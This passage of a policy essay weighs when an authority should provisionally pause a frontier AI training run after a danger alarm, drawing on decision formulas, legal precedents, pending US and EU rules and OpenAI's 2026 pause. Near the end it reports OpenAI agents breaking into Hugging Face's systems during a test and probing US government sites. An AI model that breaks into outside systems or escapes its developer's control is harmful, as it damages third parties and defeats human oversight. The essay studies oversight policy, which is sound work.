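|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5% | 30% |
| Free pause (c = 0) | 1.2% | 31% |
| Costlier pause (c = 20) | 3.7% | 24% |
| Fewer safe runs condemned (f = 0.05) | 0.9% | 32% |
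| More safe runs condemned (f = 0.5) | 6.1% | 19% |
| Fewer dangerous runs caught (s = 0.5) | 2.4% | 15% |

Making the pause free barely lowers the threshold, while halving the review's false positives lowers it by about two fifths. When a miss is much worse than a wrongful halt, adding a review multiplies the evidence threshold by roughly

(c/H + f) / s.

In the example this is (0.02 + 0.1)/0.8, or 0.15, and five sixths of it comes from f. A false alarm subjects a safe run to the pause and to a one in ten chance of a lasting halt. That chance adds an expected loss of 10 units, five times the loss from the pause itself. Even if the pause caused no loss, the threshold could fall only to about f/s of its old level, or one eighth. An inaccurate review can therefore undo most of the benefit of a short pause, though the usual argument for provisional pauses is mainly about how short they are.

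The formula has the same weakness if an authority sometimes continues a pause after a finding of no danger, because for a safe run this is equivalent to a higher f.

The values of s and f also have to describe runs that have already set off an alarm, which are not typical. If a safe model set off the alarm because it writes convincing but useless attack code, a review of the same code may make the same mistake. The review might condemn only a tenth of safe runs in general but half of those with an alarm. The threshold would then be 6.1%, not much lower than without a review. Böttcher and Felder follow the common assumption in medical research that two tests on a patient make independent errors, but they acknowledge that the results may be correlated in practice. A review therefore helps most when it uses different methods from the test that raised the alarm.

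Reviewers can reduce f by demanding stronger proof before they report danger, but they will then miss more dangerous runs. Suppose that under a stricter standard they report danger in only 2% of safe runs and 60% of dangerous ones. The threshold for pausing falls to 0.7%, but at a 5% probability of danger the expected loss rises from 21.5 to 23.9. An authority that chose its review standard to get the lowest possible threshold would therefore make worse decisions about many of the runs it paused.

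Some reviews will be inconclusive. If safe and dangerous runs are equally likely to get this result, the authority should go back to the 9.1% threshold. A run that entered the pause at 8.3% should resume, and one that entered at 12% should stay halted.

### Whether rough numbers are good enough

The ranges in the earlier example of uncertain inputs were too wide for the authority to choose between continuing and halting. The table adds the option of a pause and shows the expected losses at the four extremes, with H at 100 and the original review.

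| Probability of danger | Miss compared with wrongful halt | Continue | Pause and review | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3 times as bad | 8 | 13 | 97 |
| 2.6% | 30 times as bad | 79 | 28 | 97 |
| 22% | 3 times as bad | 65 | 23 | 78 |
| 22% | 30 times as bad | 653 | 140 | 78 |

Pausing is best in the two middle rows and second best in the others. Pausing loses an extra 5 units when the authority should have let the run continue, and an extra 62 when it should have halted the run. Continuing by mistake could lose an extra 575. So the pause is a reasonable choice for an authority that trusts its review more than its estimates of p and L.

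A pause is still not the best choice when the stakes are very large. At the worked example's 8.3% chance of danger, pausing is best as long as a miss is between about 1.7 and 48 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Beyond 48 times, the authority should order a lasting halt as soon as the alarm goes off, because the review would clear one in five dangerous runs and that risk is too great.

### Investigating while training continues

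An authority that lets a training run continue can still respond to the alarm by examining a saved copy of the model, then halt the run if it finds danger. Doctors usually work this way, since the disease continues while the laboratory analyses the sample. The comparison so far has left out this possibility, which was unfair to the option of letting the run continue.

Let r be the probability that a dangerous run does its irreversible harm before the review ends, if nobody pauses it. Suppose for now that the review is equally good either way and that the examination itself costs nothing extra. The expected loss of investigating during training is

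p(r + (1 − r)(1 − s))L + (1 − p)fH.

Subtracting the expected loss of pausing leaves prsL − c, so pausing is better only when

p > c / (rsL).

The pause helps only if the run is dangerous, the harm would have come before the review ended, and the review would have caught the danger in time. Otherwise it only adds c. If r is 5%, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. If r is 1%, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%.

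| | r = 5% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without a review | below 1.3% | below 1.2% |
| Investigate during training | 1.3% to 5% | 1.2% to 25% |
| Pause and review | 5% to 30% | 25% to 30% |
| Halt for good | above 30% | above 30% |

The 1.5% threshold is therefore mostly for starting a review. Stopping the run during the review needs considerably more evidence, and when r is 1% it needs almost as much as a lasting halt. At the worked example's 8.3%, pausing is better only if r is above 3%.

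Shortening the pause does little to lower the evidence needed. If the burden of a pause and the harm it prevents both grow in proportion to its length, halving the pause roughly halves both, and c/(rsL) stays the same. A short pause is much less of a burden than a lasting halt, but its advantage over investigating during training depends on how the danger of each day of training compares with the burden of each day of delay.

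Nobody has measured r. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier lab using figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, 18 months of development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If a dangerous run carried that much risk, spread evenly over the period, r for a two-week review would be about 3.5%, and pausing would be better when the probability of danger was above about 7%. The AI Futures Project has also suggested capping each company's existential risk at 1% a month. At that rate, r for two weeks would be under 0.5%, and a pause costing 2 units would never be the best option. The 75% and 1% figures are judgments about a company's work as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to the risk from a single run.

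Gan's distinction between two sources of danger also affects what should count towards r. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. "State hazard" comes from having an existing model in the world, and it builds up month by month. A pause stops only the step hazard. If staff keep using the suspect model inside the company during the pause, stopping its training may prevent only half of the risk. The threshold would then double, from 5% to 10% when r is 5%. The step hazard returns when training resumes, so the pause only postpones it unless somebody uses the time to learn something or make the model safer.

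The strongest case for pausing may be that it improves the review. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of dangerous runs when the run has stopped but 70% when it hasn't, perhaps because the model keeps changing or the staff they need are busy. With r at 1%, the threshold for pausing falls from 25% to 1.9%. The ten-point difference in detection matters far more than the risk of harm during the review. A difference in the other direction counts just as strongly against pausing. If reviewers caught 90% of dangerous runs while training continued but 80% when it stopped, they should never pause, even with r at 5%.

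### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Whether a pause helps or hinders the review depends partly on where the information comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. In learning by doing, expanding a technology reveals its effects, but the expansion may prove dangerous and irreversible. In learning by waiting, understanding improves over time without any expansion, but the benefits are delayed.

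Whether a model favors slow or fast adoption of a risky technology tends to depend on how it assumes society learns about the harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption should be gradual if society can learn about the risks over time. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that this result depends on learning that doesn't require people to use the technology, as might happen in a laboratory. If harms show up only in real use, and people can stop using the technology once they appear, faster adoption can be better. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the possible damage is 4 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Under Gans's payoffs, adoption is then worthwhile up to a 39% probability of damage, compared with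 25% if nobody could learn from it.

Gans's model is about adoption, but its logic applies to a training run whose dangerous ability might appear only later in training. Reviewers who examine today's saved copy may learn little about what the model could do after another month. But the case for going faster weakens when the harm is irreversible. In the version of Gans's model with irreversible harm, a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial may still want to adopt it more slowly.

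Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is evidence for learning by doing, but it is less informative about pauses that follow an alarm, since the letter didn't wait for one. An authority that acts on weak evidence should also expect good outcomes most of the time. In the worked example, eleven out of twelve runs with an alarm are safe.

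Their own proposal is a speed limit, a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A provisional pause is roughly a speed limit that keeps the cap at the current level for a few weeks. A regulator could also, for example, let training continue at a slower rate during the review, which would be less disruptive than a full pause and less risky than training at full speed.

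### Option value and irreversibility

Supporters of a pause often say that it "keeps options open". In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, turned this idea into a calculation while studying irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

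Suppose a valley will be worth 60 if developed, and either 0 or 100 if preserved, with equal probability. Preserving it is worth 50 on average, so a planner who must decide today should build. If the planner can wait a year and learn what the preserved valley would be worth, the valley will be worth 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average, which is 20 more than if the planner had to decide today. But if building now also brought in an extra 30 during the first year, the total would be 90, and the planner should build immediately.

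An irreversible action may still be worth taking, as Arrow and Fisher warned in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote in *Quasi-Option Value*. The last case matters because people sometimes treat irreversibility as decisive. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of the action, and the planner then weighs them against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann also agree with a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that option value is a product of a properly structured analysis, so an analyst can't estimate it separately and add it on. The pause formula already includes option value, which at a 5% probability of danger is the drop from 50 to 19.5. Adding a bonus for flexibility would count those 30.5 units twice.

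Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a parallel theory for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it builds. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something from it.

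The value also shrinks if the authority could learn the same thing without waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value never exceeds the value of information in the whole decision and can be far smaller. With r at 5%, investigating during training would already provide 28.5 of the 30.5 units. Pausing adds the other 2, which equals the loss it causes in the example.

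Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where the only way to learn is to go ahead with some development, such as drilling exploratory wells for oil off the California coast, from cases where research can proceed without it. In the first kind, the case for some development is stronger. They think the second kind is often more relevant to environmental damage, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. Where going ahead is the only way to learn, they add, much depends on how little development would provide the information. For an AI run, a short stretch of further training on an isolated copy of the model might be enough, rather than the whole run.

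### When a pause destroys options

A critic could use the same theory to argue against pausing, because stopping a run may also have irreversible effects, such as letting a rival take the lead or causing researchers to leave. A pause over a false alarm might also make people less willing to accept a later pause, when the danger could be real. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the harms it is meant to prevent. When both pausing and continuing carry irreversible risks, the theory does not automatically favor pausing.

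The model can include these losses in c, but they have to be fairly large to change the comparison with simply continuing. If a pause has a 10% chance of destroying something worth as much as the whole loss from halting a safe run, that adds 10 units and raises c from 2 to 12. Pausing is still better than continuing without a review when the probability of danger is above 2.7%, well under the old threshold of 9.1%, and it is better than a lasting halt when that probability is below 27%.

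The reply is much weaker when the authority can investigate while training continues. With r at 5%, pausing would be better than doing so only if the probability of danger were above 30%, and by then the authority should already have ordered a lasting halt. At the worked example's 8.3% probability of danger, r would have to be above 18%, rather than 3%, for the pause to be worthwhile. An authority that relies on option value therefore needs some reason to think that serious harm could happen during the few weeks of review, or that the review would be noticeably worse if training continued.

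## How law treats temporary measures on incomplete evidence

Judges and regulators have long ordered temporary stops on incomplete evidence. Most legal systems require less proof for a temporary order than for a permanent one, as one would expect if the argument for provisional pauses is sound. They differ in which requirement they relax. Courts accept weaker proof of who is in the right but still require that serious harm be imminent. Health authorities can often act on weaker evidence of the danger itself, but the investigation usually has to continue.

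### Preliminary injunctions in the United States

A preliminary injunction is a court order to stop doing something until the case has gone to trial. The judge has to decide quickly, on limited evidence, and may wrongly grant or refuse the order. John Leubsdorf argued in "The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1978) that the judge should make whichever decision minimizes the irreparable harm that such mistakes are likely to cause. Other harm doesn't count, because the court can compensate for it with damages after trial.

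Judge Richard Posner put this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a manufacturer of surgical staplers and its distributor. A court should grant the injunction if

P × (harm to the plaintiff) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant),

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. The plaintiff's harm is what it would suffer from a wrong refusal, and the defendant's harm is what it would suffer from a wrong injunction. The threshold for P is therefore the defendant's harm divided by the sum of the two. This is the same rule as H/(H + L), except that both harms now cover only the time until the trial.

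The formula applies fairly easily to a training run. The developer loses 2 units from the pause. The expected harm from letting a dangerous run continue is 50 units, which is the 1,000 units lost in a miss multiplied by the 5% chance that the run does its damage before the review ends. That makes the threshold 2/52, or 3.8%, compared with 5% in the earlier calculation. Most of the difference arises because Posner's formula assumes the trial always reaches the right answer, whereas the review in the example misses a fifth of dangerous runs.

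Judge Luther Swygert dissented. He thought the formula would encourage lawyers to use numbers to make their arguments look stronger, and that it would take away the discretion judges had always had. Posner replied that he was only restating the familiar factors more clearly.

The Supreme Court took a stricter line in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups sought an order restricting the Navy's use of sonar in exercises off southern California, because it could injure whales. The lower courts required a plaintiff with a strong legal case to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and said plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships is in their favor and that the order would serve the public interest. The groups lost mainly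 on the last two points, because the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to whales.

Posner's formula lets a large enough harm make up for a low probability. *Winter* limits that trade-off, because a harm that is merely possible no longer qualifies, however large it is. Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale, and she didn't read the majority as abolishing it. Appeals courts have disagreed ever since about whether the sliding scale survives. The Third Circuit held in 2017 that a plaintiff's chance of winning need not exceed 50%, but that irreparable harm must be more likely than not. Posner's court, the Seventh Circuit, used to require only a "better than negligible" chance of winning, but dropped that phrase in 2020.

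American courts accept less proof of the legal claim than they would at trial, but not much less proof of harm. In the worked example, where the probability of danger after an alarm is 8.3%, Posner's formula would support a pause. But a request for a pause based on the same alarm would almost certainly fail under *Winter* if "irreparable harm" means the catastrophe itself. A government agency might not get an easier standard, because in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Supreme Court held the federal labor board to the same four-part test.

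Legislators can avoid the difficulty by making the risk itself unlawful, so nobody has to prove that harm is likely. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in gasoline under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. The judges reasoned that danger depends on probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. This reasoning is close to the product pL in the threshold formula. It may matter for AI because a bill now before Congress would send disputes about stopping AI models to the same court.

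### Provisional measures between states

The argument for provisional pauses ends in a conclusion about an international body, so the nearest legal parallel is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The Court can order provisional measures to protect the rights in dispute until it gives judgment. It first checks that it appears to have jurisdiction. The state asking for measures must then show that the rights it claims are plausible and that the measures would protect them. It must also show urgency, meaning a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before the final decision.

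Plausibility is a much lower bar than the Court sets for a final ruling. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence to hold a state responsible for genocide. When The Gambia brought a case over the treatment of the Rohingya, Myanmar argued that such a grave accusation called for some proof of genocidal intent even at the provisional stage. The Court rejected that argument in January 2020 and ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report back after four months, then every six months. Hearings on the merits did not open until January 2026, by which time the provisional measures had been in force for six years, much longer than an AI training run.

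The Court is less flexible about urgency. In 2006 Argentina asked it to suspend construction of two pulp mills in Uruguay, on a river between the two countries, because it feared pollution. The Court refused by fourteen votes to one. It saw no imminent threat, partly because neither mill was due to start operating for about another year. A developer could similarly argue that a training run poses no imminent threat because any danger comes from using the finished model. That argument fails only if the model can do harm during training or inside the company.

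The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court for maritime disputes, was more willing to act under scientific uncertainty. Japan had begun an experimental fishing program for southern bluefin tuna in the late 1990s, and Australia and New Zealand feared for the depleted stock. In 1999 the tribunal said it could not settle the scientific dispute, but it still ordered the three countries to stop experimental fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted against their quotas. A year later an arbitration panel revoked the order because it decided it had no jurisdiction over the case, a reason unrelated to the state of the stock. The case shows that an international body can stop an experiment on contested evidence and that such an order can end.

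These bodies have no police to enforce their orders. Arizona executed the German citizen Walter LaGrand in 1999 despite an ICJ order, and the Court ruled two years later that such orders are binding.

### Food safety and drug trials

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, known as the SPS Agreement, covers measures against pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country normally needs sufficient scientific evidence to keep such a measure in place, but Article 5.7 makes an exception with four conditions. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must base its measure on the available pertinent information. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk, and review the measure within a reasonable period.

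Japan failed the last two conditions in *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999). It banned apples, cherries and other fruit that might carry the codling moth, and admitted each new variety only after exporters had shown that fumigation worked on it. The United States argued that a treatment proven on one variety would work on the others. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on whether variety affects how well fumigation works. Japan also had not reviewed its rule in the almost four years since the agreement took effect, though the information would have been fairly easy to collect. The Appellate Body could therefore rule against Japan without deciding how dangerous the fruit was.

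In a second case, *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body distinguished scientific uncertainty from insufficient evidence. Researchers had studied fire blight, a plant disease, for about two hundred years, so Japan could not call the evidence insufficient merely because some doubt remained. This is roughly Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would rule out a provisional pause for a run that evaluators had already tested thoroughly.

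European food law sets an even lower bar. Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002 allows provisional measures when an assessment of the available information identifies "the possibility of harmful effects on health" but scientific uncertainty persists. The Supreme Court held in *Winter* that a possibility of harm was not enough. Measures under Article 7 must be proportionate and no more restrictive of trade than necessary, and the authority must review them within a reasonable period.

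EU judges have limited this kind of precaution. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite incomplete evidence that it would spread resistance to humans, but said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. In *Fidenato* (2017), the Court of Justice considered Italy's ban on growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorized. It held that Italy could not rely on the general principle in Article 7 and had to meet the stricter test for emergency measures against authorized products, which requires a serious risk to be evident, not just possible.

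The clinical hold is the closest match to a pause in training, because it stops an experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can delay a drug trial or suspend one under way if it finds an unreasonable and significant risk to the participants, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The agency first tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. It may order the hold by telephone and must explain it in writing within thirty days. Once the company responds, the FDA has thirty days to answer, and the trial resumes only with the agency's permission.

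The length of a hold can vary a lot between authorities even when the safety concern is the same. AstraZeneca stopped its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a participant in Britain fell ill. The British trial resumed after six days, but the American one did not restart until 23 October.

| | Proof of danger required | Other conditions | Duration | Who must justify continuation |
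|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preliminary injunction | Irreparable harm is likely | Likely success at trial; balance of hardships; public interest | Until final judgment | The plaintiff, at trial |
| ICJ provisional measures | Real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice | Apparent jurisdiction; plausible rights; a link between rights and measures | Until final judgment | The state that brought the case, at the merits stage |
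| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Available information, where the evidence is insufficient | Duty to seek more information | Review within a reasonable period | The country that keeps the measure |
| Regulation 178/2002, Article 7 | Possible harm to health | Assessment of available information; proportionality | Review within a reasonable period | The authority |
| FDA clinical hold | Unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to assess it | Attempt to resolve the problem first, unless the risk is immediate and serious | No fixed limit | The company |

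Urgency and irreparable harm appear only in the two court rules, and the duty to investigate only in the two food rules. Urgency and irreparable harm correspond to r, the chance that a dangerous run does its harm during the review, so decision theory supports a court that refuses to act when r is very small. The duty to investigate corresponds to premise 3, that the pause will yield information. A regulator that stopped investigating would be left with a lasting measure based on provisional evidence.

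Another reason to pause a run is that reviewers might detect more once it has stopped. Neither court rule gives this reason much weight, because a judge considers what harm would happen before trial, not whether a pause would improve the trial. The clinical hold is the closest match to this reasoning, since a lack of information is enough to justify one.

The clinical hold is a misleading model for AI if its legal background is ignored, though. American law forbids giving an unapproved drug to people unless the company has first filed its plans with the FDA, so the company has to make a case for safety from the beginning. AI developers are mostly free to train what they like, so having to prove safety after an alarm would be a bigger change for them than for a drug company.

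Unlike the other measures, an injunction normally requires a private plaintiff to post security, so that the defendant can recover at least part of its losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt from this requirement. If an AI authority compensated developers for false alarms, it would spread the loss more fairly, but it would not recover the computing time lost while the chips were idle.

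### The European Union's interim measures

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a risk. Neither power is provisional, and the Commission can use the second only after an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.

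Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and there must be a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

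A prima facie finding is less than full proof, but Article 5 attaches only weak conditions to it. The Commission has a similar power in competition cases, where the threatened damage must be irreparable as well as serious and the order must run for a specified period. Article 5 omits the word "irreparable", sets no duration, and doesn't require the Commission to investigate further. Even a specified period can be long. In 2019, the Commission imposed interim measures on Broadcom for up to three years.

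The power also depends on a breach of the rules, so the Commission couldn't use it against a provider that had followed every rule and still produced an alarming model. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to use Article 5 against a training run. And since Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, a provider might argue that the Commission had no authority to add them through an implementing regulation.

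### The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, comes much closer to a provisional pause. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Six representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

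Section 8 of the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and, if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on only a "preliminary determination", before any technical assessment exists. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this.

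The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer requests the hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes all thirty, five days remain to issue the final order. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

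A final order lasts 90 days, so a model could stay suspended for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk is no longer imminent. If a review is inconclusive and the Secretary makes no finding, training resumes. Clinical holds and the pause power in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty have the opposite default, so the pause continues if a review is inconclusive.

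How much evidence a preliminary determination needs depends partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The Secretary therefore has to show that the risk is material, but not that a catastrophe is likely. An 8.3% chance of harm on that scale could well count as material, especially if the D.C. Circuit followed its reasoning in *Ethyl*.

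Imminence is harder to satisfy. The summary defines it as "present or impending", which fits a model already attacking other systems better than a test result suggesting that a run may produce a dangerous ability after two more months of training. The requirement makes sense if the only reason to pause is to prevent harm during the review, but it would rule out many pauses meant to give reviewers better conditions.

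Two features of the provisional order deserve more criticism than they seem to have had. Section 8 does not expressly require the Secretary to investigate during the 45 days. The deadline is a strong reason to investigate, and another part of the bill lets the government demand an extra assessment from the largest developers, but a Secretary who only wanted a 45-day delay could let the time run. The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the provisional order lapses first, the developer may never have it reviewed by a judge. With fines of up to $10 million a day for violations, the bill gives the Secretary a lot of power to act on a preliminary view.

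### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has supported some form of blocking power throughout 2026, but its preferred version has changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked governments to take the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's earlier ideas into legislative language but left out some of what it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

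The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The harm must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that a federal court would decide. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models for 45 days*.

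Under one bill, an official can stop a model on a preliminary view and justify the decision afterwards, while under the other, the official has to persuade a judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm the order might cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm that might result from not stopping the model.

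The draft spells out only one side of Posner's formula, the defendant's harm. A court's finding of imminent catastrophic risk partly accounts for the other side, but a fixed minimum of 50 deaths treats a risk to 50 people and a risk to 50 million alike, and only the second would justify stopping a model at a very low probability. A judge used to applying *Winter* might also expect proof that harm was likely. I doubt the power would be of much use when the evidence is as weak as a typical alarm.

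Requiring a judge has some merit. In mid-2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by blocking access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the administration gave no public explanation. A company with that experience could reasonably want a neutral decision-maker, and its rivals might come to want one too. That October, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

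At the end of November the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. The decisions should follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that they are not arbitrary or secret. His proposal drops the court petition and the word "imminent", so it could cover a training run whose danger was still months away.

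In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block a run but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He is probably right about the judgment calls, but a process can still settle in advance who makes them, how soon they expire and what the developer has to show to resume the run. Most of Section 8 sets out these rules. Amodei's outline doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. "Unacceptable" could mean an 8% or an 80% chance of disaster, and he doesn't distinguish between blocking a run for two weeks and blocking it permanently.

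## What a review can find out during a short pause

Premise 3 is that a pause will yield information that can settle whether a run is dangerous. The good review in the worked example, which catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, was only an assumption. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after an alarm. Their accounts are the best evidence so far of how much a real review can reveal in a few weeks.

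A pause has informational value only if it meets three conditions:

1. The finding could change what the authority does next.
2. The finding arrives before the pause ends.
3. Stopping the run makes the finding possible, or safer to obtain.

Even a fairly accurate review can fail to change a decision. If a run has a 1% probability of danger, a finding of danger raises this only to 7.5%, below the 9.1% needed for a lasting halt, so the run would continue whatever the reviewers found. If the probability starts at 40%, a finding of no danger lowers it only to 13%, still above that threshold, so the authority would halt the run either way. A fixed end date also forces the authority to decide based on whatever the reviewers know by then. The third condition fails if reviewers could learn just as much from a saved copy of the model while training continued.

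### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In response, OpenAI suspended any research use of its frontier models that involved running code or tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

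In August, OpenAI tied the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. In its September account, it said the two-week pause followed the break-in. Condon (2026) reports on a further stop that September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and dates the earlier pause to July. If that is right, the earlier pause began before the alarm about Astra.

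| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the break-in and pauses some reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | The two-week pause is over, but the largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the "critical" threshold |
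| 3 September | It releases Astra |

On 7 August, OpenAI also suspended any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Much of this work was still suspended on 18 August, and the company was moving its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training experiments to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

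OpenAI checked the alarm about Astra with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra could have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

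### What the pause contributed

The two-week pause did not produce the finding about Astra. The pause had ended by 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI announced its conclusion, and the tests examined a model that already existed. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the tests indicates that they required training to stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, likewise described OpenAI as pausing some work while it continued testing.

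The finding also seems to have had little effect on what OpenAI did next. The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before the announcement. OpenAI may have known the answer internally by then, but it was already applying its strictest security controls to Astra because it couldn't rule the ability out. The tests still had a purpose, since a finding that Astra lacked the ability might have allowed the company to relax some of those controls. But in the argument for provisional pauses, a finding of danger leads to a lasting halt, whereas here it led to more training under tighter controls and a release two days later.

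The slowdown mainly gave OpenAI time to build safeguards. The company isolated workloads that run untrusted code, cut riskier ones off from the internet and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This benefit is different from the information in premise 3, and it changes the calculation.

Suppose two weeks of work on safeguards would remove 80% of the expected harm from a dangerous run. With a miss at 1,000 units and the pause at 2, pausing to do the work is better than continuing without it when

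p > c / (0.8L) = 0.25%.

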